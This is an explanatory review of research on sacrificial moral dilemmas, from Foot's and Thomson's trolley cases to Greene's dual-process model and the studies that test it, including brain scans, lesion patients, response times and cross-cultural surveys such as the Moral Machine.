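# What people's judgments in sacrificial moral dilemmas show: concern for the greater good or rejection of a rule against harm

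## What is a sacrificial dilemma, and what could an answer to it mean?

A sacrificial dilemma is a case, usually imaginary, in which harming one person, nearly always by killing them, would save a greater number. Respondents can accept the sacrifice, either by judging it permissible or by saying they would go through with it, or they can refuse it. Moral philosophers wrote the best-known cases in the 1960s and 1970s. Many psychologists began using them after 2001, when Joshua Greene and colleagues scanned people's brains while they responded to a set of these dilemmas. Researchers now also present them to language models.

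Psychologists have long called accepting the sacrifice "utilitarian" and refusing it "deontological", after two families of moral theory. A person might accept out of concern for everyone's welfare, as the first label suggests, but they might also accept because they give little weight to the rule against killing, without caring about anyone in the story. Greene's account, one of several explanations of these answers, is that emotional aversion to harm leads people to refuse, while deliberate reasoning about harms and benefits leads them to accept.

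### What the trolley cases were for

Two cases appear more often than any others. In Switch, a runaway trolley (a tram) will kill five people unless you divert it onto another track, where it will kill one. In Footbridge, the trolley is again heading for five people, and you are standing on a bridge over the track beside a very large man. If you push him off, his body will stop the trolley and he will die. Psychologists use these short names, for instance Greene in *Moral Dilemmas and the "Trolley Problem"*. Most people approve of the diversion and condemn the push, though each kills one person and saves five.

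Switch descends from a case in Foot's (1967) essay on abortion, *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*. The doctrine is a Catholic principle that sometimes permits causing a harm as a foreseen side effect, even when it would be wrong to aim at that harm. Foot compared the driver of a runaway tram, who can steer towards one man instead of five, with a judge who can stop rioters from killing five hostages only by having an innocent man executed. We tell the driver to steer towards the one man, but the judge's plan appals most of us. Double effect offers an explanation, because the judge's plan requires the innocent man's death, whereas the driver would have no reason to kill the man on the track if he escaped.

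Foot rejected this answer and gave a counterexample. Suppose a hospital can save five patients by making a certain gas, but the process will release lethal fumes into the room of a sixth patient who cannot be moved. Nobody intends his death and it would help no one, yet making the gas still seems wrong. Foot concluded that the important difference is between negative duties (not to injure) and positive duties (to bring aid), and that negative duties are generally stricter. The tram driver will injure someone whatever he does, so he should injure as few people as he can. The judge, however, would be injuring one man to help others.

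Judith Jarvis Thomson named the puzzle in a 1976 paper and described a case that poses a problem for Foot's principle. The course notes *Thomson's Other Method of Trolley Cases* quote the case, in which the driver has died of shock and a passenger called Frank can turn the trolley. If Frank does nothing, he merely fails to save the five, but if he turns the trolley, he kills one, so Foot's ranking of duties seems to forbid him to act. Thomson assumed that anyone who thinks the driver may turn the trolley will think Frank may too. The Footbridge case first appeared in the same paper, according to Lillehammer in the essay collection *The Trolley Problem*.

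Thomson (1985), in *The Trolley Problem*, went back to the question with a bystander in Frank's place, and gave up the explanation that the bridge and switch cases differ because only the man on the bridge is used. Her test for whether someone is used was whether you could still have saved the five if that person had vanished just before you acted. You could at the switch, but not on the bridge. She then bent the side track round to rejoin the main one, so that only the body of the one heavy workman on it keeps the trolley from reaching the five. You now need him to save the five, but Thomson still thought you may turn the trolley, because an extra bit of track can hardly make a major moral difference.

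Thomson's replacement has two conditions. The bystander must make something that already threatens five people threaten one instead, and the means of doing so must not themselves violate any serious right of that one person. Toppling a man off a bridge fails the second condition because it wrongs him even if he lands unhurt, whereas turning a trolley onto a track wrongs nobody if the trolley then misses. Thomson called this permission a "distributive exemption" and admitted that she did not see clearly why morality should contain it. She later changed her mind and denied that the bystander may turn the trolley. Kamm (2024) devotes part of a lecture to the 2008 paper in which Thomson reconsidered the problem.

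Foot and Thomson used verdicts on cases as evidence to identify a moral principle. They assumed a reader who shares their verdicts, then varied the cases to find out what the verdicts depend on. A psychologist who uses Footbridge as a test keeps the case fixed and compares different people's verdicts. This is legitimate, but nobody designed the cases for it. Kahane (2015), in *Sidetracked by trolleys*, adds that the cases did not begin as a contest between utilitarians and their opponents, since Foot and Thomson took it for granted that utilitarianism is false and were arguing about which non-utilitarian principle is right.

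### The two theories behind the labels

On Kahane's definition, utilitarianism has two distinctive features. It is maximising, meaning that one should always do whatever produces the most total welfare, so no type of act is ruled out and harming someone is required whenever it leads to the best outcome. It is also radically impartial, meaning that everyone's welfare counts equally, whether the person is one's daughter, a stranger on another continent or oneself. Together, these features can be called "impartial maximisation".

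The willingness to push a man off a bridge follows from the maximising half of utilitarianism. The impartial half has consequences unrelated to trolleys that most people find much less comfortable. *'Utilitarian' judgments in sacrificial moral dilemmas do not reflect impartial concern* (Kahane, Everett, Earp and colleagues, 2015) mentions giving most of one's income to needy strangers in distant countries. Kahane regards the impartial pursuit of everyone's good as the core of the theory and the breaking of conventional rules as a by-product. Egoism, the view that one should do whatever is best for oneself, breaks many of the same rules. A person who rejects one such rule may also be very strict about others, such as the rule against lying, whereas a utilitarian rejects every rule that stands in the way of the best outcome.

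Deontological constraints, on the other side, are moral restrictions that may require a person not to bring about the most good, and that do not come from a special relationship such as parenthood (McNaughton and Rawling 2011, *Deontological ethics*). The standard example is the ban on intentionally killing an innocent person. Some deontologists think the ban is absolute. Moderates think it gives way when the alternative is bad enough; Rawling, in *Deontology*, calls this a "threshold constraint", one that forbids an act only up to a certain point. Foot also left room for this view. She declined to say that we may never kill one person for the sake of others, whatever the balance of good and evil, and set aside the question of what we would do if a great many people were involved.

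Let *T* be the smallest number of lives saved that, in a person's view, would justify killing one person in a given way. For an impartial maximiser, *T* is 2 however the killing happens, assuming the lives are otherwise alike. For an absolutist about pushing people off bridges, no number is large enough. A moderate might put *T* at a hundred or a million for Footbridge and at 2 for Switch, where the threat only changes direction. An answer to Footbridge with five people on the track shows only whether someone's *T* is above five, so it doesn't distinguish the absolutist from a person who would push to save ten but not five.

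The constraints also differ in kind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* (2007) separates agent-centred theories, which concern what each of us may intend or do, from patient-centred theories, which start from the victim's rights, such as the right not to be used without consent. Both kinds can permit turning the trolley in Switch, so a person can accept the sacrifice there without leaning towards utilitarianism at all.

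### Why someone might accept, and why someone might refuse

A person might accept the sacrifice in order to maximise the good impartially. They might also accept it through rule rejection, meaning that they dismiss the rule against harming, override it, or hardly feel it, whether or not they care about the greater good. Badly designed dilemmas make the two even harder to separate. Kahane reports Alejandro Rosas and Michael Koenigs's observation that in some widely used cases the killing also saves the respondent's own life, so self-interest alone is reason enough to accept it.

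A third source is a rule that itself permits the act, such as Thomson's distributive exemption or the similar but looser rules in ordinary morality. Kahane points out that commonsense morality already gives weight to numbers and lets one rule outweigh another in an emergency, as when people think it fine to lie to prevent a murder. Someone who reasons like this is weighing moral considerations against each other, without adopting impartial maximisation or rejecting the rule against harm. The least interesting source is some people's tendency to agree with whatever a questionnaire puts to them, which can be mistaken for a moral view when the question is "Is it acceptable to push the man?"

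*Sidetracked by trolleys* points out in a note that asking whether an act is "acceptable" cannot separate the utilitarian view that one is required to do it from the much weaker view that one may do it or not. In 1985, Thomson believed that the bystander may turn the trolley but need not, and that people who feel some discomfort about turning it are right to feel it. On a questionnaire, she would still have given the same answer as a committed utilitarian.

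Refusal can also have several causes. A person may be following a rule against killing, which they can apply without strong emotion. They may have an aversion to doing harm, which can make them unwilling to push someone even if they hold no principle against it. They may prefer not to act, in which case they would also hold back where acting would hurt nobody. Or they may not believe the story. Thomson made the person on the bridge an expert on trolleys who knows that a heavy weight will stop one, but readers need not accept this, and Foot conceded that such outcomes are hardly ever certain in real life.

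Doubt of this last kind can lead even an impartial maximiser to refuse. Suppose the pushed man is sure to die, and his body stops the trolley with probability *p*. On average, 1 + 5(1 − *p*) people die if he is pushed, and five die if he is not. Pushing therefore reduces the expected number of deaths only if *p* is greater than one in five. Someone who puts the chance at one in ten and refuses is making the utilitarian choice, but a researcher using the customary labels will record the answer as deontological.

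### Four imagined respondents

Suppose four people answer five questions. The impartial maximiser believes the stories as told. The egoist gives no weight to the rule against killing and expects no punishment or reward for what he does at the track. The moderate deontologist would push the man to save a thousand lives but not to save five, and accepts something like Thomson's exemption. The fourth person is averse to acting and rejects any proposal to intervene. In the killing that saves nobody, a case from Thomson's 1985 paper, the bystander turns the trolley onto the one workman even though the main track is empty.

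| | Switch: may you turn the trolley? | Footbridge: may you push the man? | Empty main track: may you turn the trolley onto the one? | Must you give your own life to save five? | Must you give most of your income to distant strangers? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impartial maximiser | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Egoist who ignores the rule | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Moderate deontologist | Yes | No | No | No | No, though some giving is a duty |
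| Person averse to acting | No | No | No | No | No |

The impartial maximiser and the egoist are both certain to say yes in Footbridge, the case researchers have relied on most to identify "utilitarians". A yes is therefore no evidence of which of the two is answering. Replacing the bridge with a crane or a lifeboat would not help if the structure stayed the same. Footbridge also does not distinguish the moderate deontologist from the person averse to acting, although Switch does.

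The maximiser and the egoist give different answers in the other three columns. The maximiser objects to a killing that saves nobody, because it makes the world worse, and thinks his own life and money should go wherever they do the most good. A respondent who says yes to everything would match the maximiser in four of the five columns, differing only on the killing that saves nobody.

Real people's motives are harder to tell apart. A shrewd egoist would say no to the pointless killing to avoid looking like a monster, so an experimenter needs subtler cases. Most respondents will also have several of these motives at once, in different strengths. Conway, in *Cognitive Science of Philosophy Symposium*, argues that no answer to a dilemma corresponds to a single psychological process, because each answer reflects the relative strength of processes that support different answers. Kahane, replying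 to Conway, notes that they also agree that a willingness to push someone else off a bridge reveals little or nothing about a willingness to give up one's own income or life.

### What it would take to call the dilemmas a measure

Psychologists call this a problem of construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what its users say it measures. No single result settles it, and researchers look for two kinds of evidence. Convergent evidence is agreement with other measures of the same trait. If accepting the sacrifice expresses impartial concern, people who accept should also tend to give more to distant strangers. Discriminant evidence is the absence of a link with a trait the test should not pick up, and callousness is the obvious candidate here. The usual reading of the dilemmas has trouble on both counts. *Beyond Sacrificial Harm* (Kahane, Everett, Earp and colleagues, 2018) reports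 either no relation or a negative one between acceptance and several measures of impartial concern, and Conway describes a robust tendency for people with more psychopathic traits to accept more often. Conway does not think this makes the dilemmas worthless. If answers depend partly on how strongly harm repels a person, people who feel little distress at others' suffering should accept more often. On that view the dilemmas are a poor test of anyone's moral philosophy but may still be a usable measure of the processes that compete when someone decides.

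## Does acceptance come from deliberation and refusal from emotion?

Greene's account, usually called the dual-process model, attributes refusal to emotion and acceptance to deliberation. These two claims need separate evidence because either could be true without the other. If only the claim about refusal is true, acceptance could just reflect rejection of the rule against harm. The claim about acceptance could link it to concern for the greater good, but only loosely, because a person can work out that five is more than one without caring about the people involved.

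### How the model works

In Footbridge, reading about the push triggers a quick feeling that it is wrong. The feeling takes no effort and, on the simplest version of the model, does not depend on how many people are on the track. The reader can also compare five deaths with one. This comparison relies on working memory, the limited capacity for holding information in mind while using it, so it takes longer and a distraction can disrupt it. The comparison favours pushing, but readers usually follow the feeling, and anyone who accepts the sacrifice has to override it. In Switch, the idea of diverting the trolley triggers little or no such feeling, so there is less to override and most people accept.

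Greene (2009), in *Dual-Process Morality and the Personal/Impersonal Distinction*, lists several possible triggers for the alarm: the harm might be intended, or direct, or involve touching the victim, or combine intention with the force of the agent's own body. Other researchers think people learn an aversion to certain types of action. The two-process claim doesn't depend on which proposal is right, and finding the trigger wouldn't prove the claim, because a single process could in principle weigh the same features against the number of lives.

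### Brain scans and response times

The loop version of the trolley case helped lead Greene to study feelings. Most people accept turning the trolley in this version, although the plan uses the workman's body, so a ban on using people does not explain their verdicts. In *An fMRI Investigation of Emotional Engagement in Moral Judgment*, Greene and colleagues (2001) thought that no other readily accessible principle explained them either, and proposed that pushing someone is more upsetting than hitting a switch.

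In each of two experiments, they scanned the brains of nine people responding to 60 dilemmas. Some dilemmas had no moral content, such as which of two coupons to use in a shop. The researchers called a moral dilemma "personal" if the proposed act would seriously injure a particular person or group, and the injury would not come from deflecting an existing threat onto them. The personal dilemmas included Footbridge and one about stealing a patient's organs to save five others. The impersonal ones included Switch and one about keeping the money from a lost wallet. Participants judged each act "appropriate" or "inappropriate".

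Personal dilemmas produced more activity than the other two kinds in areas that earlier research had linked to emotion, and less in areas linked to working memory. The second experiment replicated these results except in one of the working-memory areas. In that experiment, people also took longer to call an act appropriate than to call it inappropriate in the personal dilemmas, but not in the others. Greene and colleagues had predicted this by analogy with the Stroop task, in which people are slow to name the colour of a word's ink when the word names a different colour. They reasoned that people who accept a personal harm have to go against an automatic response.

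*A reanalysis of the personal/impersonal distinction in moral psychology research* (McGuire, Langdon and colleagues, 2009) showed that a small number of the dilemmas had produced this effect. In these dilemmas the personal harm had no compelling justification, so nearly everyone quickly rejected it. Suppose, for example, that 100 people answer ten dilemmas. In five of them, half accept and half refuse, and both answers take six seconds. In the other five, the killing is pointless and everyone refuses in three seconds. Acceptances then average six seconds and refusals four, even though no single dilemma shows a difference. Greene accepted the criticism and agreed that the response times did not support his model. His colleague Liane Young had already found the same problem.

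The scans have a different weakness. Quinlan and Cohen (2025), in *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence*, point out that the 2001 results compare kinds of dilemma and do not compare people who accept with people who refuse. Greene and colleagues (2004) did make that comparison in *The neural bases of cognitive conflict and control in moral judgment*. They used response times to identify difficult personal dilemmas, such as whether to smother a crying baby to stop enemy soldiers from finding and killing everyone, the baby included. Difficult dilemmas produced more activity in the anterior cingulate cortex, which the researchers took to monitor conflict between responses. When participants accepted the killing, they also had more activity in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, a region linked to abstract reasoning and self-control.

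Of the imaging results, this one fits the model best, but the same study linked acceptance to greater activity in part of the posterior cingulate, one of the regions counted as emotional in 2001. Greene and colleagues conceded that this challenged an overly simple division between "cognitive" acceptance and "emotional" refusal. Quinlan and Cohen object more generally to inferring a mental process from an active brain region, which is reliable only if the region does a single job. The dorsolateral prefrontal cortex takes part in many kinds of decision. The supposedly emotional areas belong to a network that is active when people's minds wander, and some recent work connects the network's activity to how much detail a person has in mind. Personal dilemmas might therefore activate these areas because readers picture the scene more vividly. That could well upset them more too, but the scans can't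 show whether it does.

### What happens when people are distracted or hurried

If accepting the sacrifice takes effort, distraction should interfere with it. Greene's group tested this in 2008, using only personal dilemmas in which the killing had a clear purpose and people tended to disagree with one another. Participants answered some of the dilemmas while doing a digit-search task, which slowed acceptances but did not affect the speed of refusals. This design avoided the problem McGuire found, and Greene considers the result better evidence than the original response times.

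However, the extra task did not make acceptance rarer. Patil, Zucchelli and colleagues (2020), in *Reasoning Supports Utilitarian Resolutions to Moral Dilemmas Across Diverse Measures*, list the 2008 experiment among those that failed to find the drop in acceptances that the model predicts. They review experiments that used distraction, time pressure, lack of sleep and other ways of making people think less or more, and cite twelve papers with the predicted result and ten without it. This count is a crude guide, because it ignores study size and because journals are less likely to publish null results, but it is hard to reconcile with a large and dependable effect.

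In one of the larger tests, reported in *Intuition and Moral Decision-Making* (2016), time pressure had no statistically significant effect on acceptance. The 543 people who answered under time pressure accepted the sacrifice in 48.6% of dilemmas, and the 559 who had to wait before answering accepted it in 45.3%. This difference was in the opposite direction from what the model predicts. In a separate experiment, 143 distracted participants accepted the sacrifice slightly less often than 168 controls, but that difference was not significant either. *Does Cognitive Load Influence Moral Judgments* (2025) still describes the effect of distraction as debated.

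Distraction may delay the comparison of lives without preventing it, which would reconcile these results. Comparing five with one is easy, so people inclined to accept could still reach the same answer a little later. This would preserve the idea that acceptance uses some attention, but it would undermine the stronger idea that people refuse because they haven't had time to think.

### Patients who feel less

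The evidence is better for the model's claim that refusal comes from emotion. Koenigs, Young and colleagues (2007), in *Damage to the prefrontal cortex increases utilitarian moral judgements*, tested six patients with damage on both sides of the ventromedial prefrontal cortex. This region, low in the front of the brain near the midline, is necessary for normal emotions, especially social ones such as guilt. In high-conflict personal dilemmas, the patients accepted the sacrifice more often than the comparison group, about five times as often according to Greene.

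A 2018 review, *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex Damage*, describes the same pattern across several studies. Patients with ventromedial prefrontal damage usually answer moral dilemmas as other people do, except when they would have to cause serious bodily harm themselves. In those cases they accept the harm more often and decide faster, and their skin conductance (a sweat-based measure of arousal) rises less. The faster decisions fit the model well, because people who lack an emotional reaction against the harm don't have to override one before accepting it.

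These patients also give a clear reason not to assume that acceptance shows concern for the greater good. Nothing suggests that brain damage made them more sympathetic to the five people on the track or made them reason more carefully about them. *Reduced empathic concern leads to utilitarian moral judgments in trait alexithymia* (2014) adds the example of patients with a form of frontotemporal dementia, who tend to lack empathy and also accept more often. In the dual-process model, either more deliberation or less aversion can lead to acceptance, and less aversion appears to explain these patients' judgments.

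The result has other possible explanations. The same patients often judge attempted or accidental harm by its outcome rather than by the agent's intention. They might therefore accept the push partly because they disregard what the agent means to do to the victim, which need not result from a missing emotional response. Jorge Moll and Ricardo de Oliveira-Souza argued that a single system integrating emotion and reasoning could explain the result. Quinlan and Cohen describe the damage as affecting the front part of the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, an area that, according to the 2004 study, helps people accept the sacrifice. If so, the damage should have made acceptance less common. Greene replied that the damage to the middle of the prefrontal cortex matters more, since without an emotional response there is no conflict to control, and that another part of the dorsolateral region still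 does the reasoning. His reply is reasonable, but he gave it after the result was known, and critics doubt that the earlier scans support assigning these separate roles to the two parts of the dorsolateral region.

Damage to other parts of the brain can have the opposite effect. In *Hippocampal Damage Increases Deontological Responses during Moral Decision Making* (2016), patients with damage to the hippocampus on both sides of the brain accepted the harm less often than healthy people in high-conflict personal dilemmas. The hippocampus, best known for its role in memory, is not part of either brain route that Quinlan and Cohen attribute to the model. Lesion evidence therefore supports a role for emotion in refusal but does not confirm Greene's account of the brain processes involved.

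### Slow answers may mean a hard choice

The model's prediction about response times could still be true after McGuire's reanalysis, since a flawed set of dilemmas can't refute it. Jonathan Baron and Burcu Gürçay proposed an alternative in which response time depends on how torn a person is. Let *a* be a person's readiness to override the rule against killing, and let *d* be the difficulty of doing so in a given dilemma. Difficulty rises if the killing saves few people or does a great deal of harm. The person accepts quickly when *a* is much larger than *d* and refuses quickly when it is much smaller. When the two are about equal, either answer is likely and both take a long time.

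A dual-process theorist can agree that close choices take longer, but the two models differ about people for whom *a* and *d* are equal. If acceptance needs a slower kind of thinking, these people should still take longer to accept than to refuse, whereas on the conflict model they should not. Rosas, Bermúdez and Aguilar-Pardo (2019) report in *Decision conflict drives reaction times and utilitarian responses in sacrificial dilemmas* that Baron and Gürçay's 2017 meta-analysis of 26 data sets favoured the conflict model.

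The conflict model also explains an awkward detail of Greene's 2008 experiment. He and his colleagues compared participants who accepted often with those who seldom did. Without the distracting task, the first group was faster to accept than to refuse, while the second was faster to refuse. Greene suggested that some additional process speeds up acceptance in people who often accept. The conflict model requires no such process, because each group is quick to give the answer it leans towards. The model has more trouble explaining why distraction slowed only acceptances, and did so in both groups.

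Rosas and colleagues tested the idea another way, in three studies with 100, 80 and 284 participants. Every dilemma involved killing one person at close quarters as a means of saving others, but the strength of the case for killing varied. In the weakest case, the killing saves five people. In others it saves 100,000, or the victim is going to die anyway, or the victim is the one threatening the five. Participants rated how right or wrong the killing was and how much conflict they felt. Acceptance rose as the case for killing became stronger. People who leaned towards accepting reported more conflict in the weak cases and less in the strong ones, so acceptance did not always come with a struggle against an emotional reaction.

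Rosas and colleagues think the dual-process model cannot explain this, because every case involves the same kind of personal killing and offers some benefit. That seems too strict, since a defender of the model could say that saving 100,000 people gives a stronger reason than saving five, and nothing in the model rules this out. The evidence is also more mixed than the paper's title suggests. Conflict was lowest when the case for killing was strongest, but its drop when the case was weakest was not statistically significant. In the one study that timed individual answers, the times did not follow the same pattern as the conflict ratings. The claim that response times depend on conflict rests mainly on Baron and Gürçay's meta-analysis.

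### Do people who refuse notice the numbers?

If an emotional reaction is enough to make people refuse, they might never consider how many lives are at stake. *Dual processes and moral conflict* (Białek and De Neys, 2017) distinguishes three versions of the dual-process model, which differ on whether people who refuse consider this.

| Version | Source of the comparison of lives | Do people who refuse notice the numbers? | Do they notice them when distracted? |
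|---|---|---|---|
| Serial | Deliberation, which starts later and only in some people | No | No |
| Parallel | Deliberation, which everyone starts at once | Yes | Less |
| Hybrid | Intuition, with deliberation available as well | Yes | Yes |

Their test uses pairs of dilemmas. In an incongruent dilemma, the rule against harm and the better outcome favour different answers, as when killing one person saves five. The congruent version reverses the numbers, so killing five people saves one and both considerations favour refusing. Someone who refuses only because of the rule should be equally confident in both. If they are less confident when refusing means letting five die, they must have noticed the numbers.

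Białek and De Neys had earlier shown that people who refuse are slower and less confident in incongruent dilemmas. Another psychologist, Gregory Koop, tracked how people moved a computer mouse towards their answer. The path bent towards the other answer in incongruent dilemmas, and it bent as much for people who refused as for people who accepted. These results count against the serial version. In 2017 Białek and De Neys ran three studies that added a distracting memory task. In the first, 261 people answered four dilemmas while remembering a pattern of dots on a grid, which was complicated for half of them and simple for the rest. The harder memory task did not reduce people's sensitivity to the numbers in any of the studies. Białek and De Neys concluded that people have intuitions both for saving more lives and against harming.

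The conclusion depends on finding no effect of distraction, and a more demanding task might have produced one. The dilemmas in the first study were also fairly mild compared with Footbridge. Three involved diverting a trolley, an airliner or poisonous fumes, and only the fourth, in which you clear a cave entrance by blowing up the man stuck in it, comes close to a direct attack. A stronger emotional reaction might make people overlook numbers that they notice easily in milder dilemmas. Even so, the results make it hard to claim that people refuse because they have not considered how many lives are at stake.

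### Do better reasoners accept more often?

Experiments that distract or hurry people change how they think for a few minutes. Patil and colleagues looked instead at lasting differences between people, across eight studies. They report 4,204 participants in total, but the samples they list for the individual studies add up to 3,411.

Their first two studies, with 1,127 and 109 participants, used ordinary sacrificial dilemmas. The measures of reasoning included a questionnaire on how much people enjoy thinking, logic problems, and the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which a wrong answer comes quickly to mind. Most measures were slightly positively related to acceptance, but the combined estimate did not differ significantly from zero. A Bayesian analysis, which can also provide evidence that no relation exists, favoured that conclusion by only 2.45 to 1, too little to settle the matter. In a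 brain-scanning study of 50 people, those who accepted more often had a thicker cortex in one part of the right dorsolateral prefrontal cortex. Patil and colleagues acknowledge that linking this to deliberation has the same problem of backwards inference as Greene's scans.

Five more studies gave a clearer result. They used process dissociation, which compares answers to congruent and incongruent dilemmas to estimate sensitivity to outcomes and rejection of harm separately. Four of the studies measured reasoning with a game in which players make two choices in a row to reach a reward. Players can repeat what earned a reward last time or use their knowledge of how the first choice affects the second, which takes more effort. Across all five studies, people who reasoned more or better were more sensitive to outcomes on average, though not every measure showed this reliably. Reasoning had no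 overall relation to rejection of harm.

Patil and colleagues conclude that good reasoners favour the sacrifice because they care more about the outcome, not simply because they feel less aversion to harm. This is good evidence against the suspicion that all acceptance comes from coldness. It is weaker evidence about how people reach their answers, because the studies are correlational and do not rule out that good reasoners are better at calming their emotional reaction when they need to. The researchers also did not measure willingness to help others to one's own detriment, so "caring about the outcome" here means giving outcomes more weight in these dilemmas.

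Other results suggest that reflection can affect judgments in different ways. Patil and colleagues cite work by Nick Byrd and Paul Conway in which people who did well on arithmetic problems were more sensitive to outcomes, while people who did well on logic problems were both more sensitive to outcomes and more opposed to harm. Kahane cites Edward Royzman and colleagues, who found that more reflective people were more likely to say that the sacrifice is permissible, but not more likely to say that it is required, which is what a utilitarian would say. These people may have thought about the rule against killing and decided that it allows exceptions.

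### The strong version and the weaker one

Defenders of the model have weakened their claims since 2001. Conway (2020), in *The Dual Process Model Is Dead; Long Live the Dual Process Model*, reports that five studies with 1,527 participants contradict the original "hard" version but leave a revised "soft" version partly correct. The hard version holds that people first feel an emotional impulse to refuse, and that only those who go on to deliberate accept. If so, acceptances should take longer, hurried people should accept less often, and people who refuse may not have noticed how many lives are at stake. The response-time meta-analysis, the mixed results with time pressure and distraction, and the work on confidence all count against the hard version.

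In the weaker version, emotional aversion to harm contributes more to refusal and reasoning about outcomes contributes more to acceptance, but both can affect the same answer. The order of the two processes doesn't matter. A person may feel a strong aversion and still accept, or may refuse after long thought. This version predicts the results from patients with ventromedial damage and the process-dissociation results of Patil and colleagues, and the null results on time pressure are compatible with it.

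The weaker version of the theory is compatible with many different results, which is a problem. Quinlan and Cohen argue that the whole theory is unfalsifiable, because nobody has specified in advance when the emotional process will become active or how the two processes compete. If an experiment fails to support the theory, a researcher can say that the dilemmas did not upset people enough. Quinlan and Cohen also argue that sorting answers into two types assumes that each answer comes from one of two kinds of reasoning, that each kind always favours the same answer, and that neither makes mistakes. The charge of unfalsifiability is too strong for the strong version, which made predictions about response times and distraction that have fared badly, but it is a fair concern about the weaker one. To test the weaker version, researchers would need to say before they collect the answers how much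 more strongly reasoning should affect acceptance than refusal, and in which dilemmas.

### Does the psychology discredit deontological ethics?

In 2001 Greene and colleagues described their conclusion as "descriptive rather than prescriptive" and did not claim to have shown that any judgment was right or wrong. Greene went much further in a 2007 essay, "The Secret Joke of Kant's Soul", where he argued that deontological philosophy is largely a rationalisation of emotional responses. On his account, these responses evolved among people who could hurt one another only at close range, so they are much stronger when we consider pushing someone to their death than when we consider killing them by flipping a switch. He argues that this physical difference doesn't matter morally in itself. Philosophers who look for a principle that condemns the push and permits the switch are therefore trying to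 justify a reaction that has no justification, and the strength of the reaction gives us little reason to believe their principle. He thinks reasoning about costs and benefits escapes this criticism because it does not depend on these responses.

The claim that the difference between a push and a switch is morally irrelevant is a moral judgment, not a finding from brain scans. It is plausible if physical force is really what triggers the alarm. If the intention to harm triggers it, Greene's argument is much weaker, since many deontologists believe that intention matters and would say that the alarm is responding to the right thing. Thomson's appeal to the rights of the man on the bridge supports a similar reply. Greene could defend the dual-process model without settling what triggers the alarm, but that question is central to his attack on deontological ethics.

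Kahane challenges the other half of the argument, which links deliberation to utilitarian answers. He argues that deliberation goes with counterintuitive answers of any kind. Utilitarianism happens to have many counterintuitive implications, and sacrificial dilemmas present one of the most extreme. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide some money and the other can accept the offer or leave both with nothing. People apparently need to deliberate to turn down an unfair offer that would still make them better off, and Kahane regards this refusal as arguably deontological. In other games, deliberation seems to lead people from an impulse to cooperate to a selfish decision. If deliberation can lead to fairness in one case and selfishness in another, it does not favour utilitarianism in particular, and it isn't a sign of impartial concern.

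His examples also have weaknesses. They come from games about money, and Rosas and colleagues note that some researchers now explain response times in cooperation games by decision conflict, much as Baron and Gürçay do for moral dilemmas. A better test would use moral dilemmas in which the deontological answer is the counterintuitive one. For example, most people think it is fine to lie to a murderer about where his victim is hiding, and only a strict follower of Kant would refuse. On Kahane's view, refusing to lie should show the same signs of effort as accepting the push. Greene's argument requires those signs to accompany the utilitarian answer, which is to lie, even though that is also the obvious answer here.

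Patil and colleagues defend a more modest conclusion than Greene's. They say we would have reason to distrust ordinary people's acceptance of the sacrifice if it came only from indifference to suffering, and that we have less reason to distrust it if people reach it by deliberating about how to reduce suffering impartially. This is sensible, but it only removes an objection to accepting the sacrifice and provides no objection to refusing it. Greene needs refusal to come from an unreliable gut reaction and acceptance to come from reasoning. If Białek and De Neys are right that people also have a quick intuition in favour of saving more lives, then evolution or upbringing presumably produced that intuition too, and Greene would have to explain why we should trust it any more than the gut reaction against the sacrifice.

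## Do refusals follow moral rules, or a weighing of costs and benefits?

People accept the sacrifice much more often in Switch than in Footbridge, although one person dies and five live in both. According to the dual-process model, the idea of pushing someone triggers an alarm that the idea of turning a trolley does not. But a rule against using people would also produce this gap, and so would a weighing of costs and benefits in which killing someone with your own hands counts heavily against the act. If people are weighing costs and benefits, those who refuse are doing the same kind of thinking as those who accept, and only their values differ.

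### How large the gap is

Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020), in *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries*, collected answers from 70,000 visitors to the Moral Machine, a website built mainly to study the ethics of self-driving cars. They decided what a man should do in Switch, in Footbridge and in Loop, where the side track rejoins the main one and the workman's body stops the trolley. On average across countries, 81% chose the sacrifice in Switch, 72% in Loop and 51% in Footbridge. The order was the same in every country. The percentages are less reliable than the order, because people chose to take part and about a third of them were young, college-educated men. In an earlier web survey by Marc Hauser and colleagues (2007), which asked whether the act was morally permissible, 85% said yes to a version of Switch and 12% to Footbridge.

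Bago, Kovacs and colleagues (2022), in *Situational factors shape moral judgements in the trolley dilemma*, tested which differences between the cases matter. They had 27,502 people in 45 countries each rate one of six trolley cases from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 9 (completely acceptable). In one case, you pull a lever that drops the man off the bridge through a trapdoor. In another, you push him off with a pole. In both cases, you use his body to stop the trolley, but only the pole requires personal force, meaning that your own muscles move him.

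The table shows how far the average rating fell at each step in the three groups of countries the researchers compared. The last column gives the total fall across both steps.

| Countries | From Switch to the trapdoor | From the trapdoor to the pole | From Switch to the pole |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eastern | 0.99 | 0.85 | 1.84 |
| Southern | 1.47 | 1.10 | 2.57 |
| Western | 1.46 | 0.59 | 2.05 |

The gap is therefore about two points on a nine-point scale, and personal force accounts for less than half of it. Participants judged pushing with the hands no worse than pushing with a pole, so touching the victim does not seem to matter in itself. *Beyond Trolleyology*, a review of research on moral dilemmas, reports that Bago and colleagues found that sacrificing one person was more accepted in Switch than in Footbridge in all 45 countries.

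These figures leave out 80.6% of the participants. Bago and colleagues excluded people who already knew such dilemmas (more than half of the sample), failed attention checks, or found the material confusing. Both steps remained clear when they included everyone, but the first shrank, for example from 1.46 to 0.72 points in Western countries.

Bago and colleagues call the first step the effect of intention, because the death is a side effect in Switch and a means in the trapdoor case. They are too confident, because the two cases also differ in a way Thomson thought important. Turning a trolley redirects an existing threat, whereas opening a trapdoor drops a man who was safe into the trolley's path. Participants were also not randomly assigned to the two cases, since those who rated Switch took part in a later study. Loop is a better comparison with Switch because you turn a trolley in both.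 In the Moral Machine data, the step from Switch to Loop accounts for 9 of the 30 percentage points between Switch and Footbridge.

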